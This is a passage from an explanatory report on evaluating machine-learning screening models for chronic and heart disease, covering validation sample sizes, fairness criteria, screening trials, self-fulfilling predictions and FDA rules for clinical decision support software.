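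Recalibration may not correct every error. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026) notes that PREVENT has underestimated risk in Black patients, veterans, people in deprived areas and people with Medicaid or no insurance. PREVENT accounts for the chance that someone will die of another cause first, but it combines cancer, overdose, suicide and injury in one category. The paper argues that this leads to underestimates where overdoses and injuries are unusually common, and that standard recalibration cannot fix the problem. This is a proposed explanation, and differences in access to care could produce a similar pattern.

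The choice of algorithm may matter more in a new database than in the one used to train the model. John and colleagues trained four kinds of model for dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder in six databases and tested them in eleven. Logistic regression and boosted trees generally ranked patients better than two kinds of neural network, particularly in databases not used for training. The neural networks needed much more data to perform as well, so their disadvantage might be smaller in very large datasets.

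### How many cases an external test needs

As with recall in cross-validation, the precision of an external test depends mostly on the number of cases. For an AUROC of about 0.75 and a disease that affects few of those tested, a standard approximation gives

95% interval ≈ AUROC ± 0.56 / √(number of cases)

The Bangladesh study fits this well. With 355 deaths, the interval around 0.730 was 0.700 to 0.758. In the split within 2014, with about 53 deaths, the interval around 0.753 was wider, at 0.673 to 0.831.

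| Cases in the test | AUROC of 0.75 | Recall of 85% | Ratio of observed to predicted cases, if the true ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 0.08 | ± 10 points | 0.76 to 1.31 |
| 100 | ± 0.06 | ± 7 points | 0.83 to 1.21 |
| 200 | ± 0.04 | ± 5 points | 0.87 to 1.14 |
| 500 | ± 0.025 | ± 3 points | 0.92 to 1.09 |

The last column is based on an assumed prevalence of 5%. A hundred cases are enough to show that a model has failed completely, but about 200 is a reasonable minimum for telling an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.75. Estimating a recall of 85% to within three percentage points takes nearly 550 cases, as calculated earlier.

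Researchers need enough cases from each group they want to examine separately. If 5% of people have the disease, a validation study needs about 4,000 people to include 200 cases. If an ethnic group makes up a tenth of the population and has the same prevalence, the study needs about 40,000 people to include 200 cases from that group, unless researchers deliberately recruit more of its members.

In very large studies the opposite problem arises, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. In the telephone-survey test of the diabetes model, the AUROC was 0.723 for men (confidence interval 0.721 to 0.725) and 0.712 for women (0.710 to 0.714). The paper reports this difference as non-significant (P = 0.142), which cannot be right because the intervals do not overlap. The error hardly matters, because a difference of 0.011 is small whether or not it is due to chance.

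### The same recall in two groups

A model can have a similar AUROC in two groups and still affect them differently. Suppose it has a recall of 85% and a specificity of 70% in both, but the disease is twice as common in the second:

| Per 10,000 people | Prevalence 4% | Prevalence 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 340 | 680 |
| Cases missed | 60 | 120 |
| Healthy people flagged | 2,880 | 2,760 |
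| Positive predictive value | 11% | 20% |

About one in nine flagged people in the first group has the disease, compared with one in five (20%) in the second. To reach 20% in the first group with the same recall, the model would need a specificity of about 86% in that group. Raising the threshold for that group would not achieve this, because it would also lower recall.

Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) shows that the conflict is unavoidable:

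false positive rate = recall × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

If two groups have the same recall and PPV but different prevalences, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model detects no cases or produces no false positives.

### Missed cases that nobody recorded

These calculations assume that the records include every case, but doctors test some groups more than others. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each include 800 with the disease. Doctors have diagnosed 90% of these cases in group A and 60% in group B. In both groups, the model flags 85% of the diagnosed cases and 55% of the undiagnosed ones.

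| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 720 | 480 |
| Recall according to the records | 85% | 85% |
| Missed cases according to the records | 108 | 72 |
| Missed cases in reality | 144 | 216 |
| Actual recall | 82% | 73% |

The model misses 50% more cases in group B than in group A, but in the records, recall appears equal and group B appears to have fewer missed cases. A larger dataset of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

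Under-diagnosis in a group also lowers the risks that a model predicts for that group, so fewer of its members may be tested in future. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, cite estimates that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension are undiagnosed. They studied kidney disease in UK records, where the odds of a urine test within six months were about ten times as high for patients with diabetes as for others, so kidney disease is more likely to go unnoticed in people without diabetes.

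Their method treats each patient's true stage of disease (none, early or late) as unknown. It uses the dates and results of tests to estimate how quickly the disease progresses and how often doctors test each group. It then estimates how many people without diabetes would be diagnosed with the disease if doctors tested them as readily as people with diabetes. An ordinary model predicted too few of these diagnoses. For every one it predicted, 1.55 would be expected under equal testing. For a model trained on the corrected data, the ratio was 1.01.

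The extra diagnoses in that comparison are estimates from the same method, so the ratio of 1.01 is not independent proof that the correction works. Better evidence comes from the simulations, where the researchers knew the true values and the ratio improved from 1.34 to 1.02. The method also assumes that the disease only gets worse and that the confirmatory test is never wrong. To check the method properly, researchers would have to test people at random within each group, as described earlier.

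### Competing definitions of fairness

*Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a review of models built from health records, sorts the usual criteria for fairness between groups into three families. Independence requires the model's output to be unrelated to group, so that, for example, the model flags the same share of each group. Separation requires recall and specificity to be equal across groups. Sufficiency requires a given prediction to mean the same thing in every group, so that a predicted risk of 10% matches an observed rate of 10% in each. This family also includes predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive value.

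Researchers use separation most often. Of the 12 studies in that review that used such criteria, nine measured separation, three independence and one sufficiency. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found a similar pattern across 272 studies. In 184 of them, researchers compared measures such as accuracy or recall between groups, but only nine examined calibration.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, concentrate on calibration instead. They note that many of the criteria are mathematically incompatible and that the choice should depend on the clinical use. The reasoning behind net benefit supports calibration. If a test is worthwhile above a risk of 5%, it is worthwhile for anyone above that risk, in any group, provided that its benefits and harms are the same for them.

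In a hypothetical example, everyone has a risk of either 12% or 2%, the model gets every risk exactly right, and the programme tests people whose risk is above 5%.

| Per 10,000 people | Group with 8% prevalence | Group with 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 12% risk | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| People with a 2% risk | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 43% | 82% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 12% |

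The programme treats people with equal risks equally, but it misses 40% of the cases in the second group and 10% in the first. To raise recall to 90% in the second group, it would have to test another 6,000 people with a 2% risk to find 120 more cases, while people in the first group with the same risk would still not be tested.

Supporters of equal recall can reply that calibration is too easy to satisfy. If the model gave everyone in the second group the average risk of 4%, it would still be calibrated but would find no cases. Low recall can mean that the inputs contain too little information about a group, and better inputs could then improve recall for that group without extra false alarms.

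Researchers can check independence without knowing who has the disease, which helps when they distrust the recorded diagnoses. But independence is hard to defend as a goal for screening if prevalence really differs between groups, because it would move tests from people at higher risk to people at lower risk.

Fahim and colleagues consider equal performance across groups an appropriate goal when biased inputs or labels cause the gap, but they do not expect equal AUROCs when the outcome is harder to predict in one group from the available information. Their example is Dhaka, where the AUROC was 0.667, compared with 0.756 in Rajshahi. They suggest that survey answers about household conditions explain fewer of the deaths in wealthier areas. With only 28 to 63 deaths in each of the eight regions, the link with wealth could be due to chance.

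At a single threshold, one of the heart attack models by Bin Tareaf and colleagues had a recall of 75.4% in women and 89.0% in men. Using separate thresholds for women and men nearly closed that gap but widened the difference in positive predictive value from 3.8 to 7.0 percentage points.

Which difference matters more depends on what happens to the people flagged. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) measured such trade-offs in large clinical datasets. It recommends fairness audits only where researchers can relate the results to the effects of the intervention the model triggers. In the constructed example, equal recall might justify 50 extra blood tests for each additional case, but probably not 50 extra biopsies.

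## Does screening with the model improve health?

Even a model that works well in every group improves health only if people attend the confirmatory test, doctors treat those who have the disease, and early treatment works better than later treatment would have.

### From a flag to treatment

Suppose the model flags 85% of people with the disease, 60% of those attend the confirmatory test, and 70% of those with a confirmed diagnosis start treatment. The share of cases who reach treatment is

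0.85 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.36

Of the 500 people with the disease in the earlier example, the model flags 425, the clinic diagnoses 255, and about 179 (36%) start treatment. Raising recall to 95% would increase the share treated to 40%. Raising attendance to 80% instead would increase it to 48%, so improving attendance, for example with a better invitation letter, might do more good than improving the model.

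The gain in health is smaller still. If a tenth of the 500 would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and treatment prevents three in ten of these events among the 179 who receive it, the programme prevents about 5 of the 50 events. Doctors would also have diagnosed some of the 179 soon without screening, so for them the programme only brings treatment forward.

Losses between flagging and testing can be much larger in practice. *Identification of undiagnosed atrial fibrillation using a machine learning risk-prediction algorithm* (Hill, Groves and colleagues, 2022) describes PULsE-AI, an English trial in which a model flagged 944 people for heart-rhythm tests. Family doctors ruled out 176 as unsuitable, for example because they were housebound or receiving end-of-life care. The other 768 were invited, and 256 agreed to take part, which is 27% of those flagged.

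### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

In 1968, James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote a report for the World Health Organization with ten criteria for deciding whether to screen for a disease. AUROC and recall are relevant to only one of them, the need for a suitable test. Several others also affect whether a screening model is worth using:

| Criterion | What it requires of a programme that uses a model |
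|---|---|
| A recognisable early stage | The model finds disease before symptoms would have led to a diagnosis |
| A well-understood course | Doctors know how often the disease found this way goes on to cause harm |
| An accepted treatment | Treatment helps people whose disease is at this stage |
| An agreed policy on whom to treat | Doctors know what to do about borderline results |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment | The clinic can test and treat the people the model flags |
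| A test people accept | People agree to the use of their records and attend when invited |
| A reasonable cost | The total includes confirmatory tests and treatment |
| A continuing process | The programme scores people again as they age |

Atrial fibrillation (AF) has an accepted treatment, but its course is less certain when screening finds it. Peter Noseworthy, a cardiologist who studies AF screening, told Healio that "we do not know if screen-detected AF carries the same risk" (*AI-guided, targeted screening can detect undiagnosed AF in high-risk adults*, 2022). A home recorder can reveal a single 30-second episode in someone who feels well, while patients diagnosed in ordinary care may have longer or more frequent episodes. Nadarajah and colleagues used a Finnish registry to estimate the stroke risk of people with high FIND-AF 2.0 scores. Everyone in the registry had already been diagnosed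 with AF, so the estimate may be too high for people found by screening.

### Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis

Screening can seem to help patients even when it does nothing for them. Suppose a woman with diabetes dies of a heart attack at 70. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 60, she lives for ten years after it. If screening finds the disease at 55 and earlier treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 70 but lives for 15 years after diagnosis. This apparent five-year gain in survival is called lead-time bias.

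*Effect of screening for type 2 diabetes on risk of cardiovascular disease*, a Danish study by Simmons, Griffin and colleagues (2017), compared people diagnosed with diabetes in practices that had offered screening with people diagnosed in other practices. This comparison could be biased because screening finds people at an earlier stage of their disease, which can make their outcomes look better.

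Length bias arises because screening is more likely to find slow-developing disease. Suppose that each year ten people develop a fast form of a disease, which causes symptoms after one year, and ten develop a slow form, which causes symptoms after eight. On any given day, about ten people have the fast form without symptoms and 80 have the slow form without symptoms. One round of screening would find eight slow cases for every fast one, although doctors would diagnose equal numbers without screening. Patients found by screening would do better on average because more of them have the milder form.

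Overdiagnosis means finding disease that would never have harmed the person. An 84-year-old man might have a few short episodes of atrial fibrillation that he never notices, and die of cancer two years later without having had a stroke. Screening would give him a diagnosis, an anticoagulant and a higher risk of bleeding, with no benefit. Doctors cannot tell at the time that he is overdiagnosed, because another man with the same recording might have a stroke.

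Researchers can avoid lead-time and length bias by randomly choosing who is offered screening, then counting deaths from the same date among everyone in both groups, including people who don't attend or don't have the disease. A trial that counts only diagnoses also avoids a misleading comparison of survival times, but it counts every overdiagnosed patient as a success.

### Ten years of diabetes screening

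The ADDITION-Cambridge trial tested a programme much like those that screening models are meant to support (Simmons, Echouffo-Tcheugui and colleagues, 2012, *Screening for type 2 diabetes and population mortality over 10 years*). In 33 general practices in eastern England, a risk score identified 20,184 people aged 40 to 69 who were likely to have undiagnosed diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned 28 practices to screening and five to no screening. People found to have diabetes received intensive treatment in 15 of the screening practices and routine care in the other 13.

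The screening practices had 16,047 high-risk patients and invited 15,089 of them, of whom 11,737 (78%) attended. Those who attended had a finger-prick blood test first, and those with raised results had further tests. The programme diagnosed diabetes in 466 people, about 3% of the high-risk group.

Over a median of 9.6 years, 1,532 people in the screening practices and 377 in the much smaller control group died. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 1.06 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.25). Screening produced no detectable reduction in deaths, but the interval is compatible with anything from a 10% reduction to a 25% increase.

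The small number of diagnoses explains much of this result. If 15% of the 466 people diagnosed would have died during the trial without screening, and early treatment prevented a fifth of those deaths, screening would have saved 14 lives. That would reduce deaths in the whole high-risk group by only about 1%, too small an effect for the trial to detect. The trial does show that inviting high-risk people to screening is unlikely to reduce deaths much in the group as a whole.

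*Long-Term Effect of Population Screening for Diabetes on Cardiovascular Morbidity* (2015) followed this up with a questionnaire seven years after the practices were assigned. Among 1,945 respondents, 12.4% of the screening group and 13.5% of the control group reported a heart attack or stroke, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Self-rated health, smoking and physical activity were also similar. People with a negative first test did not adopt less healthy habits, which is some evidence against one possible harm of screening. But only 47 respondents had diabetes found by screening, and the questionnaire could not include people who had died.

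A larger Danish study had a similar result. Simmons, Griffin and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of population screening for type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular risk factors*, compared 153,107 people in practices that offered screening with nearly 1.76 million in other practices. Screening began with a risk questionnaire, which had a recall of 76% and a specificity of 72% in a pilot. Only 18% of the screening group attended a test, and 1% were diagnosed with diabetes. The hazard ratio was 0.99 both for death and for cardiovascular events, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.02.

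This non-randomised study shows how misleading a comparison of volunteers can be. People who attended screening had a 25% lower death rate than the control group, but the screening group as a whole had almost the same death rate as the controls. Most of the 25% difference must reflect the kind of people who attend.

The trial's prescription records also suggest how much sooner screening got people treated. In 2003, 0.44% of the screening group collected drugs to lower blood sugar, compared with 0.19% of the controls. By 2008 the figure was 2.38% in both groups. Ordinary care had brought the controls to the same treatment rate within a few years, so early detection had less opportunity to make a difference.

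These programmes used simple risk scores and a single round of screening, so a better model with repeated invitations might have a larger effect on health. Evidence from other trials is scarce. *Screening strategies for adults with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a Cochrane review, found only one trial that compared diabetes screening with no screening.

### Trials that counted diagnoses

Most randomised trials of machine-learning screening measure whether doctors find more disease. Several have tested models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to screen for a low ejection fraction. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and these trials counted 50% or less as low. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, confirms whether the ejection fraction is low.

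*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which randomly assigned 120 US primary care teams to see the model's results or provide usual care. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a Taiwanese trial that randomised individual hospital patients. The table compares the results of both trials with those of PULsE-AI and of the high-risk groups in the Swedish trial described at the start.

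| What doctors were looking for | People compared | Diagnosed with screening | Diagnosed without it | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, US primary care | 22,641 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.32 (1.01 to 1.61) |
| Low ejection fraction, Taiwanese hospital | 13,631 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.50 (1.11 to 2.03) |
| Atrial fibrillation and related rhythms, England | 1,880 at high risk | 5.6% | 4.9% | 1.15 (0.77 to 1.73) |
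| Atrial fibrillation, Sweden | 1,480 at high risk | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.75 (0.95 to 3.2) |

The ratios are odds, hazard or risk ratios, which are similar when few people have the outcome. The last ratio is calculated from the numbers of diagnoses in the Swedish trial.

The ECG models clearly increased diagnoses, but usual care found most of the cases too. Among the 6% of EAGLE patients with a positive result from the model, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 19.5% when they could see that result and 14.5% when they could not. Doctors who could see the result arranged an echocardiogram for only half of these patients. The model would probably have helped more people if doctors had acted on its results more often.

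*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these two trials with one in pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Screening raised diagnoses by 36%, or one extra case for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this finding as high in its text but low in its summary table. The lower rating is easier to defend, because doctors knew which patients had the AI result, and every woman in the Nigerian trial's AI group had an echocardiogram, which would find more disease even if the model were useless.

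In the English atrial fibrillation trial, 9.4% of the people who came for testing were diagnosed, compared with 4.9% of the control group. Hill and colleagues emphasise this difference, but the people who were tested had chosen to come. The fair comparison includes everyone the model flagged, and there the difference was only 0.7 percentage points.

The trial's figures give a rough estimate of what testing added. Of the flagged people who did not have the tests, 4.1% were diagnosed through ordinary care. If the invitation made no difference to this group, about 7% of those who had the tests would have been diagnosed anyway, and testing added about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 99 diagnoses across both groups. Four authors worked for Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells an anticoagulant, so the emphasis on the more favourable comparison calls for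 some caution.

*Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022) reports that 10.6% of high-risk volunteers received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, compared with 3.6% of similar patients under usual care. The study matched the two groups on recorded traits but did not assign people at random, so unrecorded differences between volunteers and others may remain.

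In Sweden, screening also affected treatment. According to *Systematic, randomized atrial fibrillation screening using detailed phenotyping*, 86% of newly diagnosed patients in the invited groups received anticoagulants, compared with 48% in the uninvited groups. The heart recordings showed other rhythm problems in 65 people, three times as many as had atrial fibrillation on the recordings. Most of these findings led to extra clinic visits, and nobody knows how many people benefited.

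The largest trial, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026), found no increase in diagnoses. It randomly assigned 205 British general practices, with more than 1.5 million patients, to a control group or to receive a stethoscope with algorithms designed to detect signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the stethoscope group was 0.94 times that of the control group (interval 0.86 to 1.02).

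Doctors rarely used the device, recording 12,725 examinations with it, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf reports that use declined in some practices because the stethoscope added steps to appointments and did not fit well with the record system. The article also treats the higher detection rate among examined patients as a sign that the device worked well, but this is weak evidence because doctors are more likely to examine the hearts of patients they already suspect of having heart disease.

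All these trials concern the heart, so they provide little evidence about how models for diabetes or kidney disease would perform. They also measured diagnoses over periods of 30 days to 20 months, so they don't show whether the patients live longer or have fewer strokes.

### Trials that counted strokes and deaths

*When medical AI is lifesaving* (Topol) reports that 88 randomised trials of medical AI had been published by 2024, none with reducing deaths as its main aim. The first trial with that aim was *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), which involved 15,965 patients in Taiwan. A model analysed patients' ECGs and, in the alert group, warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

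This is good evidence that a model's output can save lives, although the upper end of the interval is close to no effect. It is less relevant to chronic disease screening because the patients were already in hospital, and high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. A screening programme contacts people who feel well, and any benefit may take years to appear.

Atrial fibrillation screening comes closer. *Systematic, randomized atrial fibrillation screening using detailed phenotyping* summarises three trials that counted strokes, although none of them selected people with a machine-learning model:

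| Trial | How it looked for atrial fibrillation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP | Handheld recordings for two weeks at age 75 or 76 | Found new disease in 3%; modest net benefit |
| STROKESTOP II | A blood test to decide who needed more ECG testing | No significant difference in strokes and other clots |
| LOOP | Recorder under the skin, ages 70 to 90 | Found disease in 32%; no significant reduction in strokes and other clots |

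Screening in the LOOP trial found by far the most atrial fibrillation but did not clearly reduce strokes. One plausible explanation is that very short episodes carry little risk, so treating them prevents few strokes. In the Swedish machine-learning trial, 5 of the 21 patients whose disease appeared on the two-week recording spent less than an hour in atrial fibrillation. If this explanation is right, a more sensitive search can lead to many more diagnoses with little improvement in health.

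### Predictions that come true because of treatment

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients when a clinic uses it, even if its AUROC stays good or improves. Checking that a model still performs well after a clinic starts using it is therefore not a safe substitute for a trial.

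In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer to ease symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients whom a model expects to live at least six months. The model relies on how fast the tumour is growing, since patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

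Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy improves six-month survival only for those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC for predicting survival | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Under the old policy, 80 of the 130 survivors had slow-growing tumours (a specificity of 0.62), and 50 of the 70 patients who died had fast-growing ones (a recall of 0.71). AUROC, here the average of the two, was therefore 0.66. Under the new policy, the fractions were 80 of 110 and 70 of 90, which raised AUROC to 0.75. The model's predictions look better because 20 more of the patients it predicted would die did die.

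Screening programmes usually treat people at high risk, which can make the model look less accurate even as health improves. Suppose 1,000 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 1,000 have a 5% risk. A clinic uses a model to find the first group and gives them a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks in that group fall from 200 to 100, but AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.59, and the predicted risk of 20% is now twice the observed rate. A clinic that judged the model by these figures might stop using it, even though screening and treatment had prevented 100 heart attacks.

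van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a clinic starts using it, then either it has not changed who gets treatment, or it has changed treatment only for people whom the treatment does not affect. In both cases, the model has made no difference to the outcome it predicts.

The proofs assume that there is one yes-or-no predictor, that either everyone or nobody had the treatment beforehand, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real clinics rarely meet these conditions. AUROC can also fall because the patients have changed or the model has stopped working, so a fall does not prove benefit.

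The argument also applies mainly to forecasts. If a model is used to detect diabetes that is already present, later treatment cannot change whether the person had it on the day of the prediction. Verification bias, described earlier, can still make such a model look better than it is.

### When is a randomised trial necessary?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or clinics can use the model and others cannot. Comparing patients before and after a clinic adopts the model is weaker, because treatments and other policies may change at the same time. They accept that smaller clinical studies may be the next best option when a cluster trial is not feasible.

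The main argument against always requiring a trial that measures deaths is how large it would have to be. If screening reduced deaths by 1%, as in the ADDITION-Cambridge illustration, a trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would also take years, and the model might be out of date by the time the trial ended.

Researchers therefore often measure diagnoses in a trial and then simulate how those diagnoses would affect health. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, did this with data from EAGLE. The approach is reasonable if there is already good evidence that treating the patients found by screening helps them. Net benefit, which researchers can calculate before any trial, likewise depends on the benefit they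 assume for each true positive.

*AI-Powered Precision* reports that the PULsE-AI screening strategy would cost £3,994 per quality-adjusted life year (one year in full health), far below the usual British limit of £20,000. But the trial's main comparison did not show that the strategy found more disease, let alone that it prevented strokes. The low cost estimate therefore depends on assumptions that the trial did not confirm.

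A weaker design is easiest to justify when trials have already shown that screening for the disease improves health and the new model only changes who is invited. Researchers could then apply the old and new selection methods to the same population and check whether the new one finds more cases of similar severity. The case for a trial with health outcomes is much stronger when the model finds milder or earlier disease than previous treatment trials studied. The LOOP result shows that diagnosing more such cases may not bring a clear benefit.

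Experts still differ on how much evidence is needed to recommend screening for atrial fibrillation. Healio reported in 2022 that the US Preventive Services Task Force considered the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening people aged 50 and over without symptoms. European guidelines from 2024 advise doctors to consider systematic screening from age 75, or from 65 for people with other stroke risk factors.

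A health service could run a trial while it introduces screening, without delaying screening for everyone. If it can invite only some of its patients each year, it could choose the order at random, then use existing records to compare strokes and deaths between those invited early and those still waiting. The ADDITION-Cambridge researchers similarly used national records to track deaths, so they did not need to contact 20,000 people.

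## What evidence do regulators require?

A health service that wants to use a screening model may first have to check whether the law treats the software as a medical device. That depends mainly on its intended use, meaning what the maker says the software is for and who is supposed to use it, and not on how high its AUROC is. For example, a model that estimates diabetes risk may be a device if hospitals use it to decide which patients to test, but if they use it only to forecast clinic staffing needs, it is administrative software, which US device law excludes.

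### The US exemption for clinicians' software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

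| Criterion | What the law requires | A model that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals or patterns from equipment such as an electrocardiograph | One that detects diabetes from chest X-rays |
| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | The same X-ray model, because FDA does not count the image itself as medical information |
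| 3 | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease | A phone app that tells its user to have a blood test |
| 4 | It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software | A risk score whose maker keeps the inputs secret |

Models that use ordinary health records usually meet the first two criteria. A single blood glucose result in a patient's record counts as medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. FIND-AF 2.0 uses only age, sex and ten recorded conditions, so it should meet both.

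Tools for patients fall outside the exemption because the third and fourth criteria refer to a health professional. The exemption depends on someone with medical training being able to question a bad recommendation, which a patient usually can't do. FDA therefore treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although under other policies it doesn't enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. This could affect screening by post. If software sent invitations to everyone above a threshold and no clinician looked at the list, its maker would struggle to argue that a professional was reviewing each recommendation.

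The fourth criterion concerns validation. FDA recommends that makers describe, in plain language, the data used to develop the model and the results of the studies that tested it, so that clinicians can judge whether the people studied resemble their own patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs.

One of the guidance's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it is still a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, does not show whether the development and validation data were independent, and does not say which variables most influenced a recommendation.

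The maker of an exempt model needs to give clinicians evidence for it, but FDA does not review that evidence before the model is sold. The guidance sets no minimum AUROC or recall, so a maker could disclose a cross-validated AUROC of 0.70 from a single hospital and leave clinicians to decide whether that is good enough.

### Are disease risk scores exempt?

Under the previous version of the guidance, from 2022, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. This brought tools such as those that predict sepsis or stroke under FDA oversight, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. Critics of the guidance included Scott Gottlieb, who headed the agency from 2017 to 2019 and set out his concerns in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025).

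FDA dropped the statement on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version of the new guidance on 29 January. As the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the guidance does not declare risk scores exempt. Software still fails the third criterion if it gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output. But FDA added a policy of "enforcement discretion", under which it does not intend to enforce device law against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements of the exemption.

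The example closest to chronic disease screening is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Law firms describe its status differently. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) states that such software could satisfy the third criterion, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* states that it can qualify as non-device software. Gonzalez and Newberger read it as failing the criterion, but as software FDA has decided not to regulate.

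The FDA text supports Gonzalez and Newberger. The cardiovascular example appears in a list that illustrates the new discretion policy, not in the separate list of software that meets the third criterion, such as reminders for preventive care. The confusion is understandable because the guidance introduces the first list as software that "otherwise" meets the criteria, and a quick reader could miss that word. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

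For now, a maker can sell the software without FDA review under either an exemption or enforcement discretion. The exemption is written into law, but FDA can withdraw its discretion by revising a guidance document, which it does not regard as binding.

The policy's limits are also unclear. The cardiovascular software would lose its protection if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. A five-year diabetes forecast is clearly far from the 24-hour case, but Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not say where between the two the line falls. The National Law Review observes that FDA also does not explain how it will judge that only one option is clinically appropriate. That is awkward for screening, because a doctor could reasonably test a patient at moderate risk now, test next year or do nothing.

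A maker might avoid the problem by changing what the software displays. FDA accepts lists of options under the third criterion, and one of its examples of exempt software uses blood glucose results and a diagnosis of prediabetes to suggest next steps, such as more frequent visits or referral to a specialist. Two products could therefore use the same model, with the same recall and errors, but differ in legal status because one displays "risk 12%" and the other lists three options for the doctor.

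### Clearance by comparison with an existing device

Models that remain under FDA oversight face requirements that depend on risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes to market:

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one in intended use, technology and performance |
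| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk devices of a new kind | General and special controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence supports approval |

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them through the 510(k) route. The total was more than 1,250 in July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank.

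If an existing device catches 87% of cases and a new one catches 86% at a similar specificity, the new one may well be equivalent. A clinic can then expect the two devices to be about equally accurate. But if the existing device was never shown to improve patients' health, equivalence doesn't show that the new one does.

The evidence the FDA expects depends on the device, its use and the earlier product it resembles, and the agency sets no general minimum for AUROC or recall. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. The draft advises them to test on data kept separate from development and to report results for relevant groups of patients. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that completing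 it was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### The evidence behind one authorised device

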